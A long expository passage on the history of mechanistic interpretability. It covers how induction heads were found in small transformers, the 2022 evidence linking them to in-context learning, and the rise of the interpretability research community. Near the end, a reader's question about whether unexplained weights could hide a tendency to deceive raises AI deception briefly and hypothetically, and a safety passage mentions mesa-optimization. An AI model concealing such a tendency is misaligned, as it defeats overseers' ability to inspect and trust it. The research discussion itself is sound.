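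Most heads in these models copy. By the team's measure, 10 of the 12 heads in one model made the token they attended to more likely to come next. Copying is a primitive way of learning from context, but such a head relies on what it learned in training about which words plausibly follow which. It cannot use the fact that one token followed another earlier in the same text.

To see why, take the sequence A B C A, where each letter stands for an arbitrary token. The head should attend from the last A to B, because B followed A before. But in a one-layer model, the key at B's position depends only on B and its position. In C B A A, B is still the second token and the last A is still the fourth, so the attention score between them is the same, even though B now follows C. Attending a fixed distance back doesn't help either, because the distance to the earlier A varies from text to text.

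### The induction circuit on four tokens

With a second layer, later heads can use the output of earlier ones. Elhage and colleagues distinguish three kinds of composition, according to which of the later head's matrices reads the earlier head's output. Q-composition changes the later head's queries and K-composition changes its keys, so both affect where it attends. V-composition changes what it copies.

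The induction circuit needs only K-composition. In the first layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies that token's identity into the stream at the current position. It can attend this way because these models encode positions as waves, so a shift by one place is a rotation that W_QK can learn. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023), a theoretical analysis of the mechanism, describes the copying as a remapping, in which the copied A becomes a different vector from the A that marks a position's own token. When B follows A, the stream at B's position then contains both "this is B" and "the token before was A".

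The induction head is in the second layer. It must be in a later layer than the head whose output it uses, because heads in the same layer run in parallel. Its keys encode the "token before" part of the stream and its queries encode the current token, so the query at the last A matches the key at B's position. The table gives invented scores for the four tokens and the special start token that the models place before every text.

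| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start | A | B | C | A |
| Written by the previous-token head | nothing | after start | after A | after B | after C |
| Score from position 4 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| e to the power of the score | 2.7 | 1 | 54.6 | 1 | 1 |
| Attention | 0.045 | 0.017 | 0.905 | 0.017 | 0.017 |

The start token gets a score of 1 because the real heads attend to it when they find no match, and they copy almost nothing from it.

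The OV circuit then copies B. Suppose full attention to an ordinary token raises its logit by 4. With an attention weight of 0.905, B's logit rises by 4 × 0.905 = 3.62, which multiplies its odds by about 37. If A, B and C each started with a probability of 2%, B's probability rises to 43%. When B does come next, the loss falls from 3.9 nats to 0.8.

The second head depends on the previous-token head. If the previous-token head is removed, the second head has nothing to match at B's position, so that position's score drops to 0 and its attention to 0.15, the same as C's. B's probability is then only 3.4%, and A, which occurs twice, becomes more likely than B.

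In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Neel Nanda, one of the paper's authors, illustrated the mechanism with "James" for A and "Bond" for B. Nanda said that a single repeated word is a poor use of it, since a comma or "said" may follow "James" the next time. Longer repetitions are more valuable, such as a forum post that quotes an earlier one. A model that recognises a repeated passage of 30 tokens after the first five can easily predict the other 25, which probably explains why models devote so much capacity to induction. Long repetitions also make the heads easy to spot, because each token in the repeated passage attends the same distance back, producing a diagonal stripe in a plot of the attention weights.

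### Checking the mechanism

Elhage and colleagues found the circuit by measuring how strongly each second-layer head of a two-layer model read from each first-layer head. Their original diagram showed one significant kind of connection, from a single previous-token head to the keys of several second-layer heads. A bug in their software had distorted the diagram, and they published a corrected version with an explanation. The corrected diagram still shows that connection, but two of the induction heads also read from a head that attends to the last several tokens.

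The real circuit is somewhat more complex than the four-token example. On AXRP, Nanda said the paper's claim that small models use only K-composition was "probably just wrong", and mentioned work by the research group Redwood Research that suggested induction heads match longer stretches of text. If a headline reads "Red cat found in Berkeley" and the text below repeats "Red cat found in", a match on "in" alone is weak evidence that "Berkeley" comes next. To match the whole phrase, both the query and the key must carry information about earlier tokens, which requires Q-composition as well as K-composition.

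In a more demanding test, Elhage and colleagues drew a sequence of random tokens from the vocabulary and repeated it three times. The text had no grammar or familiar phrases, so having learned which words go together could not help. The induction heads still attended to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token. This is good evidence that they apply a general rule rather than storing many common word pairs.

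The team also looked for the rule in the weights, using eigenvalues. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only stretches or flips, and the eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so. In an OV circuit, a positive eigenvalue means that attending to a certain combination of tokens raises the logits of that same combination, which is roughly what copying means. A random matrix has as many positive as negative eigenvalues on average. Three invented OV circuits for a vocabulary of two tokens show both the value of the test and its weakness:

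| OV circuit | Attending to A changes the logits of (A, B) by | Attending to B changes them by | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies | (+3, +1) | (+1, +3) | 4 and 2 |
| Predicts the other token | (+1, +3) | (+3, +1) | 4 and −2 |
| Copies only on average | (−1, +2) | (−4, +5) | 3 and 1 |

The third circuit passes the test even though attending to A lowers A's logit and raises B's. The eigenvalues always add up to the sum of each token's effect on its own logit, here −1 + 5 = 4, so a large positive effect for one token can outweigh a negative effect for another. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged such cases and treated positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying, but not proof.

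The same test applies to where a head attends. For an induction head, the relevant table scores each possible current token against each possible token just before the attended position. Positive eigenvalues in this table mean that the head favors positions where the two tokens match. All the induction heads in the model had strongly positive eigenvalues in both the matching and copying tables. The team considered whether this was circular, since it had selected these heads by their K-composition. But strong composition does not determine the sign of the eigenvalues, so the result could have contradicted the theory. The matching result is more informative than the copying result because most heads in the one-layer model had already passed the copying test.

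Finally, the team checked whether it had been right to ignore V-composition, in which one head moves information that an earlier head has already moved. Each such pair acts like an additional "virtual" head, and many individually unimportant pairs might together matter a lot. Ordinary ablation cannot remove these pairs because no single activation corresponds to them. The team instead ran the model repeatedly with its attention weights fixed, replacing each head's output with a saved one to limit how many heads information could pass through. Removing the pairs had little effect on the loss in this model, although Elhage and colleagues thought they might matter more in larger ones.

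The circuit also bears on the older dispute about whether attention weights explain a model's output. An induction head's attention shows which earlier token the head is about to repeat, but not that the choice depended on the token before that one, or on another head that put the information there. A gradient may miss this dependence too. If B's score in the example were 10 instead of 4, B would get 99.97% of the attention, and a small change to its key would make almost no difference. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that a gradient-based method could then assign little importance to the first A, although the whole prediction depends on it.

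### A second algorithm in GPT-2

The same behaviour can come from a different circuit. Olsson and colleagues reported evidence of a "pointer-arithmetic" mechanism in GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model. In the sequence A B C A, an earlier head attends from the last A to the first and copies its position instead of its identity, so the residual stream at position 4 contains "position 1". The induction head's query rotates this one step forward to "position 2", which matches the position of B. This is Q-composition, because the earlier head's output enters the query. The mechanism requires positions to be in the residual stream, where heads can copy them. GPT-2 adds them there, but the models of Elhage and colleagues supplied them only to queries and keys, so those models could not use this mechanism.

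GPT-2 seems to have the parts for both versions. *Duplicate token neurons in the first layer of GPT-2* identifies three first-layer heads that attend almost entirely to copies of the current token, as the pointer version requires. *Talking Heads* (2024) traces K-composition from a previous-token head in layer 4 to an induction head in layer 5. A more recent variant appears in masked diffusion models, which fill in hidden tokens and can use text on both sides of the gap. According to *Induction in Both Directions* (2026), these models' induction heads combine Q- and K-composition. The hidden position has no token of its own to use as the query, so an earlier head has to supply a neighbouring token.

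These variants complicate the universality claim. Olah and colleagues had wanted evidence that the same weights connect the same features in different models. Two heads that continue repeated text may not meet that standard, since one may match tokens and the other positions. The behaviour could recur across models while the circuit depends on details such as how a model encodes position.

### What carried over from InceptionV1

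The central method of the vision work also worked on language models. Researchers could still read an algorithm from trained weights, predict what it would do on unusual inputs, and check the prediction. The two architectures are also more closely related than they look, since Elhage and colleagues showed that a convolution is equivalent to a set of heads that each attend to one fixed relative position, as the previous-token head does. Researchers still expected universality too, because studying toy models made sense only if their mechanisms recurred in useful ones. The team reported that large models also form many induction heads, mostly built on a previous-token head, and announced a second paper arguing that these heads are central to in-context learning.

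Feature visualization did not carry over to language models, because tokens, unlike pixels, cannot be changed slightly. It was also less necessary for attention-only models, because their tables relate tokens to tokens, which need no interpretation. Heads and the paths between them replaced neurons as the unit of analysis. The number of paths grows very quickly with depth, so researchers have to choose which ones to study. On AXRP, Nanda agreed that nobody could reasonably interpret all of them in a larger model.

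The greatest limitation is the absence of MLP layers, which contain about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. The method can explain less than the remaining third, because many attention heads exchange information with MLPs. MLP neurons apply a nonlinear function, so researchers cannot simply multiply together the weights on either side of them. They would have to study these neurons as Olah's group studied curve detectors, starting with what each one responds to. Elhage and colleagues had found few neurons they could interpret. The main exception was a group about 5% of the way through the model that often responded to short phrases with similar meanings. They felt they understood the one-layer models, but even these were like a large database, in that nobody could keep all the contents in mind despite knowing how it works.

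In 2021, the term "induction head" covered a cluster of behaviours and mechanisms that tended to occur together. A few months later, Olsson and colleagues could not reverse-engineer induction heads in models with MLPs, so they defined them by behaviour alone. Under their definition, an induction head is any head that, on a repeated sequence of random tokens, attends to the token after an earlier copy of the current one and raises the attended token's logit. They could then count induction heads in models of any size, but the count no longer showed which circuit produced the behaviour.

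## The case that induction heads drive in-context learning, 2022

In a paper published on 8 March 2022, Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads, and circuits that work in much the same way, might account for most in-context learning in large transformers. Nobody could read such circuits from a large model's weights, so they relied on indirect evidence. They compared this approach to neuroscience, where researchers learn what a part of the brain does by watching it develop, studying patients with injuries or recording from a few cells.

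Olsson and colleagues also had a safety reason for studying in-context learning. A model that learns from its prompt can change its behaviour after training, which makes it harder to predict. Some researchers worried that a model might run its own optimization process while reading a prompt, a possibility known as mesa-optimization. Olsson and colleagues saw no evidence of this in their models.

### Two meanings of in-context learning

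The term "in-context learning" became popular with GPT-3. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) put worked examples of a task in the prompt, typically 10 to 100, and then asked the model for one more answer without changing its weights. On TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, GPT-3 was right 64.3% of the time with only an instruction, 68.0% with one example and 71.2% with several, the last figure being its few-shot accuracy. They also found that examples often helped larger models more.

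Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had instead broken down a model's loss by each token's position in the text. Olsson and colleagues adopted this approach because it does not depend on a choice of tasks. Their measure, the token-loss difference, is the difference between the average loss on the 500th token of a passage and the average loss on the 50th. They chose the two positions somewhat arbitrarily. The first 50 tokens are usually enough to identify the language and type of document, and the 500th is near the end of the 512-token passages they used.

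A gain of 0.4 nats corresponds to a 1.5-fold rise in probability, but this is a geometric mean, and the gains may be very uneven across tokens. Suppose nine tokens in ten are no easier to predict at position 500 than at position 50, while the probability assigned to the tenth rises from 1.5% to 82%. The loss on that token falls by 4 nats, so the average loss falls by 0.4. Induction heads should produce uneven gains like these because they help a lot with repeated text and very little with other text.

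An example in Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Gain New Understanding From Simple AI* (2022) shows how the two meanings differ. If a prompt contains the question 48 plus 76, the answer 124 and then the same question again, a model can copy the answer. If the prompt contains several solved sums and then a new one, there is no answer to copy, yet large models can often solve it. New sums are so rare in ordinary text that solving them would barely affect the token-loss difference, but few-shot tests consist of problems like these. Olsson and colleagues noted that the two measures are correlated on average, but acknowledged that theirs cannot isolate any particular behaviour.

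### Scoring heads and choosing models

To apply their behavioural definition of an induction head, Olsson and colleagues gave every head two scores, each averaged over ten sequences of random tokens:

- **Prefix matching.** They repeated a string of 25 random tokens four times and measured how much of its attention the head gave to the tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current one.
- **Copying.** They calculated how far the head raised the logit of the token it attended to, compared with the logits of other tokens. The score runs from −1 to 1.

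In small attention-only models, both scores agreed well with the team's earlier eigenvalue measures. However, the copying score counts only a head's direct effect on the model's output, so it can be low when later layers further process what the head produces.

The study covered 34 models, each from a single training run. Twelve were small, with one to six layers, and half of these had no MLPs. The team trained them on about 10 billion tokens and saved 200 snapshots of each during training. It also trained small models of the same design on a dataset of internet books. Six full-scale models ranged from 4 layers and 13 million parameters to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters, with only 14 or 15 snapshots each. The rest were models with a modified architecture and ordinary models for comparison.

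The team ablated attention heads only in the small models. The first twelve of these have 504 heads in total, and the team performed more than 50,000 ablations by repeating them at many points in training. Doing the same for the largest model would have taken far more compute, because it has 1,600 heads, compared with 72 in a six-layer small model, and each run takes roughly 300 times as much.

### A sudden change early in training

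The token-loss difference, which measures how well a model uses its context, rose abruptly from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and stayed there for the rest of training. Olsson and colleagues called this a phase change, by analogy with melting ice. They placed it between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, which is 1–2% of the way through training for large models. For the small models, they gave a range of about 1 to 3 billion. They estimated that over 75% of the final difference forms in this window. For that to be true, the difference must be 0.1 nats or less at the start of the window.

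Induction heads formed in the same window, except in one-layer models, which formed none and never developed much in-context learning. The change also left a bump in the overall loss curve, which normally flattens as training goes on but here became steeper for a while. This is remarkable because the loss is an average over many thousands of tokens, and an ability such as arithmetic would make no visible difference to it.

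To see whether the models' predictions were changing in a new direction, the team recorded each snapshot's loss on the same 10,000 tokens. It then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most, to plot each model's training as a path in two dimensions. The paths turned sharply during the phase change, except those of the one-layer models. On AXRP, Nanda could not say what the two dimensions represent, so the turn suggests that something important changed but does not show what.

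Olsson and colleagues compared the models' losses on individual tokens before and after the phase change, using the opening of the first *Harry Potter* book. The models became much better at completing "Dursleys," a name that recurs in the passage, but worse at predicting "Potter" in the first mention of "Mrs Potter," because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before. Many kinds of progress could explain the improvement, but the new mistake is specific to induction. The team presented the passage as an illustration rather than systematic evidence.

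The researchers also looked for outside causes of the phase change. The schedule for weight decay, a setting that keeps weights small, did not change until about 5 billion tokens into the small models' training. The learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, rose over the first 1.5 billion tokens, and this increase overlaps with the small models' phase change. But one-layer models trained in the same way did not go through the phase change. All models trained on one dataset saw the same text in the same order, so their agreement is weaker evidence than their number suggests. The small models trained on books, which also went through the phase change, are more independent evidence.

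As Olsson and colleagues emphasized, this evidence does not establish that induction heads cause the improvement. Perhaps models first learn to combine heads in different layers when the improvement occurs. Induction heads would then form, but other mechanisms that require two layers might form too and cause some of the improvement.

The timing is also much less precise for the full-scale models. The team saved snapshots of them at doubling intervals, so four of the six have only one snapshot between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens. With such large gaps, two gradual changes could look sudden and simultaneous.

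Finally, the mechanism could change later in training while the token-loss difference stays the same. Models keep getting better at predicting the 50th token, so for the difference to hold steady, they must also keep finding ways to better predict the 500th. Olsson and colleagues therefore thought their argument was stronger for the phase change than for a fully trained model. Why the heads form so abruptly was a separate question. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) said that relatively little was still known about it.

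### Induction heads in a single layer

A more convincing test is to change whether induction heads can form and see whether in-context learning changes with them. An ordinary one-layer model cannot have induction heads, because its keys contain no information about the preceding token. Olsson and colleagues built "smeared key" models, in which each head mixes every key with the one before it:

new k_j = σ(α) · k_j + (1 − σ(α)) · k_(j−1)

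Each head learns its own number α during training, and the function σ converts it to a value between 0 and 1. If σ(α) is 1, the head works normally. The first key in a text stays as it is because no key comes before it. Suppose that σ(α) is 0.1 and the text is the usual start token followed by A B C A. Suppose also that the query at the last A scores 5 with A's original key and 0 with any other. The scores are then as follows.

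| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | start | A | B | C | A |
| Score with ordinary keys | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| Score with smeared keys | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

The ordinary head attends to the two copies of A. The head with smeared keys puts over 90% of its attention on B, as an induction head would, without relying on an earlier layer.

If induction heads cause most of the phase change, one-layer models with smeared keys should go through it, and deeper ones might go through it earlier than usual. If induction heads are only one of several causes, part of the improvement should come early and the rest at the usual time. The results supported the first prediction. With smeared keys, the one-layer model went through the phase change, unlike the ordinary one-layer model, and the two-layer model went through it earlier than the ordinary two-layer model.

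Nanda pointed out on AXRP that this evidence relies on an understanding of the mechanism rather than on anyone's judgement of which heads count as induction heads, so it is fairly independent of the other arguments. But smeared keys let a head use the preceding token for any purpose. A head could learn to respond to "York" only after "New", for example, which doesn't involve repetition. The experiment therefore shows that access to the preceding token is enough to produce the phase change, and induction is the most obvious use of that access.

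Olsson and colleagues concluded that induction heads are the "minimal mechanism" for a large improvement in in-context learning, and that larger models may have other mechanisms. The models they trained with smeared keys had only one or two layers, so the experiment provides little evidence about large models. Kaplan and colleagues had earlier found that loss falls smoothly as models grow, but that models with fewer than two layers deviate from the trend. Olsson and colleagues suggested that those models do worse because they have no induction heads.

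### Removing heads from small models

Olsson and colleagues regarded ablation as by far their strongest evidence. They ran a model normally and recorded where every head attended. They then ran it again with one head's output set to zero, forcing all the other heads to attend where they had before. This isolates the information the ablated head passes on. It also hides the role of previous-token heads, because an induction head keeps its recorded attention even when the output of the previous-token head that guided it is set to zero.

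In small attention-only models, induction heads appeared to provide almost all of the token-loss difference, from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Removing one also partly reversed the phase change, moving the losses on the 10,000 tokens back towards their earlier pattern. The inference is sound for these models because their logits are almost exactly a sum of separate contributions, one directly from the current token and the others from attention heads. The current token contains no information about the earlier text, and the team could measure each head's contribution by removing that head.

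MLPs make the ablation results harder to interpret. Removing a head may disrupt neurons in later layers, causing damage that has little to do with the head's function. A mechanism that normally uses two heads may also work fairly well with one, in which case removing either seems harmless. Olsson and colleagues therefore considered the ablations conclusive evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning in small models with or without MLPs, but only suggestive evidence that they contribute most of it in models with MLPs.

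Surprisingly, removing most of the other heads increased the token-loss difference. This happens because a model can predict some tokens from either general knowledge or the context. Suppose a model's loss is 4.0 nats on the 50th token and 3.6 on the 500th. Removing a head that holds general knowledge might raise these losses to 4.3 and 3.7. The later loss rises less because the model can often rely on repetition late in the text. The difference grows from 0.4 to 0.6 even though the model has become worse at both positions. A larger token-loss difference therefore does not always mean a better model.

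Olsson and colleagues reported two heads that did not fit their account and left them unexplained. In the six-layer attention-only model, one head developed late in training and was not an induction head, yet removing it had an effect similar to undoing the phase change. In the six-layer model with MLPs, removing one of the induction heads changed the token-loss difference in the opposite direction from removing the others.

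### Heads that translate and match patterns

Copying repeated text is much simpler than the in-context learning that people find impressive. To connect the two, Olsson and colleagues looked in their 13-billion-parameter model for heads that pass the test on random tokens but also do something more abstract, and they described three.

| Head | Layer, out of 40 | Prefix matching | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|
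| Copies repeated text | 21 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| Translates | 7 | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| Matches patterns | 8 or 26 | 0.94 | 0.69 |

(Olsson and colleagues give layer 8 for the last head in their table and layer 26 in their text.)

Olsson and colleagues tested the translation head on a sentence in English followed by its French and German versions. As the model reads a later version, the head attends to the word in an earlier version whose meaning should come next, jumping back and forth where the word order differs. Its copying score is low, and it does not always raise the logit of the correct translation directly. They guessed that later layers complete the translation. Nanda said on AXRP that heads like this work in several directions, such as from French to English and from English to German.

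To test the pattern-matching head, the researchers generated lines that contain a month or a colour, then an animal or a fruit, and then a number. The number is 0 for a month and an animal, 1 for a month and a fruit, 2 for a colour and an animal, and 3 for a colour and a fruit. When the model predicts the number, the head places about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the same type. It would place about 25% there if it attended to all earlier lines equally, and about 50% if it considered only one of the two words. The head must therefore use both words together at least some of the time.

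Olsson and colleagues selected these examples by hand. They reported seeing many induction heads that translate but did not count them, and they did not remove any of these heads to see whether the model relied on them. The examples show that one head can do both literal and abstract matching, but not how much of the model's in-context learning comes from such heads. The team claimed only that the examples make the hypothesis plausible.

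The known mechanism suggests how induction heads could match tokens by meaning as well as literally. An induction head compares the current token with the token before each earlier position. If previous layers have replaced the tokens with representations of their meaning, the same comparison will match an English word with its French equivalent. Nanda argued that this is also an efficient way to search a text. To record that ten names are all relevant to one another, a model could store 90 links from one name to another, or it could map each name to a single "is a name" feature and look for matches, which takes only ten entries.

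Olsson and colleagues also reasoned that induction heads must contribute something to in-context learning in any model that has them. An induction head works like a nearest-neighbour algorithm, which predicts from the most similar past cases and improves with more cases. In two-layer attention-only models, the only other explanation they could think of was simple copying heads. One-layer models also have copying heads but show little in-context learning, so copying heads cannot explain the improvement. The team could not reverse-engineer the abstract heads in the large model, so it remains a conjecture that those heads use the same circuit with richer features.

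### Two outside replications

The team invited outside researchers who were already studying induction heads to comment, and published two replications with the paper. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported that induction heads reliably appear in two-layer attention-only models, usually with previous-token heads in the first layer. Redwood also tested how well a simple description captures each head. It replaced the head's attention scores with those of an idealized head, and compared the resulting loss with the loss after removing the head. A perfect description would recover 100% of the performance lost by removing the head.

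The rule "attend to the previous token" recovered 99% of the previous-token head's effect. A rule of attending to exact matches, and otherwise to the first token in the text, recovered about 65% of the induction head's effect. Adding matches of two tokens in a row recovered another 10%. The basic rule therefore explains most of the induction head's effect, but about a quarter remained unexplained even with the addition, in one of the simplest models that can have such a head.

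Tom Lieberum, then a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, applied the behavioural definition to public models and found likely induction heads in GPT-2 and in GPT-Neo, a family of open models, mostly starting around the middle layers. When the text repeated a paragraph of *Harry Potter*, one such head in the largest GPT-2 model attended from nearly every repeated token to the token that had followed its first occurrence. This was evidence that induction heads also occur outside Anthropic's models. Both replications examined whether the heads exist and how they work, but not whether they drive in-context learning.

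### From small models to large ones

Olsson and colleagues graded their evidence for each type of model. They rated the evidence that induction heads are responsible for at least some in-context learning as strong for small models and medium for large ones. The table gives their grades for the more ambitious claim that induction heads are responsible for most in-context learning.

| Evidence | Small, attention only | Small, with MLPs | Large |
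|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of the phase change | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
| Smeared keys | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Ablation | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | None |
| Examples of abstract heads | None | None | Plausibility |
| Understanding of the mechanism | Weak, mechanistic | None | None |
| Similarity of small and large models | None | None | Analogy |
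| Overall | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

For large models, the overall grade depends on the timing of the phase change, but these models have the fewest snapshots, so "medium" seems generous. Jacob Hilton of OpenAI gave a more modest reading, telling Quanta Magazine that the paper claimed "only that the induction heads seem to be involved."

The last argument in the table is that small and large models are similar on nearly every measure. All models with more than one layer go through the phase change, form induction heads and end up with about the same token-loss difference. Olsson and colleagues asked why, if large models used a different mechanism, there was no visible sign of it. Nanda agreed with this reasoning but called it "kind of cheating" to count it as a separate argument, since it only extends the others to larger models.

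Induction heads formed in the last layer of small attention-only models, but mostly in the first half of the models with 24 and 40 layers. The distinction between induction heads and other heads was also less sharp in the full-scale models. Those with more than 16 layers had a few heads that attend as induction heads do but make the attended token less likely. Nanda called these anti-induction heads and did not know why they exist. These differences make the analogy between small and full-scale models less close, but they do not refute the hypothesis.

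The alternative that Olsson and colleagues found most compelling is that other kinds of cooperation between heads also develop during the phase change. Large models have many more heads and have room for mechanisms that small ones do not. Above a certain size, these mechanisms could together contribute more to in-context learning than induction heads do, without changing any of the timing measurements. Ablation could distinguish the two possibilities, but the team had not done it on large models.

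Some earlier findings were also hard to reconcile with the hypothesis. O'Connor and Andreas found in 2021 that removing everything but the nouns from the context could slightly improve a model's predictions, which is odd if the model depends on exact sequences. Olsson and colleagues replied that this happened only in models retrained on the altered text, and that the differences were small. Xie and colleagues found that an older type of network, the LSTM, learned better from context than transformers did on an artificial dataset. Olsson and colleagues suspected that the data lacked the kind of structure that transformers benefit from.

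The most puzzling result was that the token-loss difference was about 0.4 nats both for a two-layer model and for one with 13 billion parameters. Other choices of position gave similar results. Large models predict better, but they gain most of their advantage in the first ten tokens. According to Nanda, the largest model was already about one nat better than the smallest full-scale model at the 10th token, and about 1.2 nats better later on. Almost none of this advantage affects a measure that starts at the 50th token. Olsson and colleagues suggested that 0.4 nats may be harder for a large model to achieve, since it has already made the easy improvements. They could not explain why this difficulty should so exactly offset the large model's greater ability, and Nanda was still confused by it in 2023.

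Brown and colleagues had found that few-shot accuracy often improves more with examples in larger models, but the token-loss difference barely changes with model size. Induction heads could therefore produce most of that 0.4-nat difference in models of every size, even if the few-shot learning that made GPT-3 famous depended largely on something else.

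## Why the work persuaded people and how a community formed, 2020–2024

Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence that induction heads drive in-context learning in large models as only correlational. Saphra and Wiegreffe still chose the induction head as their example of a mechanistic explanation in 2024, although they came from an older community of language researchers with some reason to resent the newcomers. The result gained this standing partly because people had good reasons to believe it, and partly because those who believed it taught, funded and hired one another. These two causes are easiest to separate by starting with what a sceptical reader could have checked when the papers came out.

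### What readers could check

Olah's group kept its claims small so that mistakes would be easy to expose. Olah and colleagues pointed out that a claim about the behaviour of a small enough circuit becomes a question of mathematics. Because Google had released a trained InceptionV1, readers could check claims about curve detectors by looking up the weights and doing the calculations, whereas with a saliency map they could only judge whether it seemed sensible.

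The seven arguments about curve detectors impressed people partly because there were seven of them. How much the number adds depends on whether the arguments can fail for the same reason. Suppose a reader starts with even odds that a neuron detects curves, and each argument is three times as likely to succeed if it does as if it doesn't. Seven independent arguments would raise the odds to 3⁷ (2,187) to 1. If the four arguments from the neuron's responses always succeed or fail together, and so do the three from the weights, they count as only two arguments and raise the odds to 9 to 1.

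The truth probably lies between these figures. Photographs, drawings and rotated photographs are different tests, but all could miss a rare second trigger that nobody thought to look for. The weights offer a partly separate check, because a strong second trigger should have strong connections of its own. Olah and colleagues saw no sign of one in the weights they could interpret. The hand-built network adds the most evidence, because a network built from false labels would be unlikely to respond to curves, even if the labels seemed plausible to the analyst who wrote them.

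The evidence was thinner where people disagreed. Olah and colleagues wrote that all seven techniques would work on high-low frequency detectors with some changes, but that some took a lot of effort for neurons as complex as the dog-head detector. Readers therefore got the fullest argument for the easiest case, and anyone who became confident that neurons in general are meaningful was extrapolating from it.

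The group had also sought criticism before it published. Olah began trying to explain neurons by their weights in 2018, gave a keynote on the ideas at a visualization workshop in 2019, and presented them informally at several research institutes. Olah and colleagues credit the neuroscientist Brian Wandell with pressing them in 2019 about tuning curves, which plot a cell's response as one property of the stimulus changes, and about the importance of families of neurons. Tuning curves and neuron families both became part of the case for curve detectors.

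Outsiders were less able to check the claims about large language models because Anthropic owned the full-scale models. But Olsson and colleagues acknowledged, even in their abstract, that the evidence for these models was weaker. Anyone could test the mechanism in a small transformer, and outsiders did. In addition to the two replications that came with the paper, *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* found that a simple account similar to the paper's explained 35% of the loss in a two-layer model, while a more general account explained 89%.

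### Microscopes, cells and Kuhn

*Zoom In* also made its case by analogy. Olah and colleagues described how new instruments had started whole sciences by letting people see more detail, as the microscope did for cell biology, and asked whether deep learning had reached a similar, if more modest, point. They modelled their three claims on three that Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept versions of Schwann's first two, but his third, that cells form much as crystals do, was badly wrong. The article ends with Robert Hooke, whose *Micrographia* contained the first picture of a cell. According to the article, microscopes had languished for about fifty years before Hooke's drawings turned them into a scientific tool.

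These historical comparisons are not evidence about neural networks. Schwann is in the textbooks because two of his three claims were right, and scientists whose bold claims were all wrong are mostly forgotten. Interpretability researchers worried that others found their work too qualitative, and Olah and colleagues used the comparison with Hooke to encourage them, since the discovery of cells was qualitative too. But many qualitative observations came to nothing, and researchers on the wrong track could give the same answer. Kuhn's idea of a pre-paradigmatic field was similarly convenient, since it made the lack of an agreed standard look like a normal stage and left room for the group to propose its own. Kuhn did not mean it as praise, however, and Olah and colleagues acknowledged that researchers in such a field struggle to be productive.

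The analogies were still of some use. Schwann's mistake was a reminder that one of the three new claims might be false, and the comparison with biology suggested a test. If brains and artificial networks learn the same features, biologists might find a feature in an animal that was first seen in a network. Olah and colleagues thought this would be extremely strong evidence for universality, and some neuroscientists had suggested high-low frequency detectors as a candidate. The newsletter Dynamically Typed called the article's evidence for the first two claims substantive and also praised its history of microscopes.

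### The first readers in AI safety

AI safety researchers discussed *Zoom In* online as soon as it appeared. Evan Hubinger, who had already written about Olah's wish to make machine learning more like a natural science, argued that the three claims could be the start of a field. Once people accept that networks contain meaningful features and circuits, finding a new circuit is legitimate research, and if universality holds, a finding about one network applies to many. This argument adds no evidence for the claims, but it helps explain their appeal to newcomers, who could each take on a circuit of manageable size.

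One reader doubted that small claims about parts of a network would add up to an understanding of the whole. In Conway's Game of Life, a grid of squares that switch on and off according to a simple rule, anyone can work out what a single square will do next, but the only obvious way to find out what it will do a million steps later is to run the game. Others replied that a trained network differs from a random computation because it has learned from a world full of recurring structures, such as trees and cars, and should reflect them. This is a good reason to expect meaningful features, but a weaker reason to expect that understanding every circuit would mean understanding the network.

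Another reader asked whether, even if researchers could account for 95% of a network's weights, the other 5% might contain something dangerous, such as a tendency to deceive. One suggestion was to rebuild the network from the 95% and measure how much worse it performed, much as the group later did on a small scale with curve detectors. Another reply was that a network would be unlikely to conceal something so important unless it was actively trying to. A critic answered with the example of recurrent networks, which read a text one token at a time and keep a running memory. Such a network might learn a simple procedure with a handful of states and, without trying to hide it, still store it in a form that is very hard to untangle.

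The last objection concerned residual networks, in which each layer adds a change to a running total. When such a network is very deep, its computation looks more like a gradual reshaping of the data than a series of steps a person could follow. This difficulty later arose with transformers, which are also residual, and Elhage and colleagues managed to read circuits only in small transformers without MLPs.

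### From a journal to forums and chat groups

Olah had co-founded *Distill*, so the journal was not a neutral judge of the Circuits thread. He and his co-authors discussed the work in an open chat channel on the journal's Slack, where outsiders gave detailed feedback. At least one of them, Stefan Sietzen, developed many of the ideas further.

*Distill*'s editors suspended publication in July 2021, three months after the thread's last article. Anthropic published its work on transformers on its own website, as long illustrated articles much like *Distill*'s. Olsson and colleagues didn't post their paper to a preprint server until September 2022, six months after it first appeared.

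The community that grew up around this work made little use of academic channels. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, until mid-2023 most of its research appeared on blogs, on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in Slack and Discord groups, or at invitation-only workshops. Many members came from outside language research, and some from outside machine learning altogether. Members often joined because they believed language models might threaten humanity's survival and that understanding the models would reduce the danger. A few argued against publishing at all because the findings might help others build more dangerous systems.

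Forums let people share early results quickly and criticise them in public, as the reaction to *Zoom In* shows. But no referee checks whether the work in a forum post has been done before. Many established language researchers did not know that the community existed, and Saphra and Wiegreffe suggest that community members may have interpreted these researchers' absence from the forums as a lack of interest.

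### Guides, tools and training

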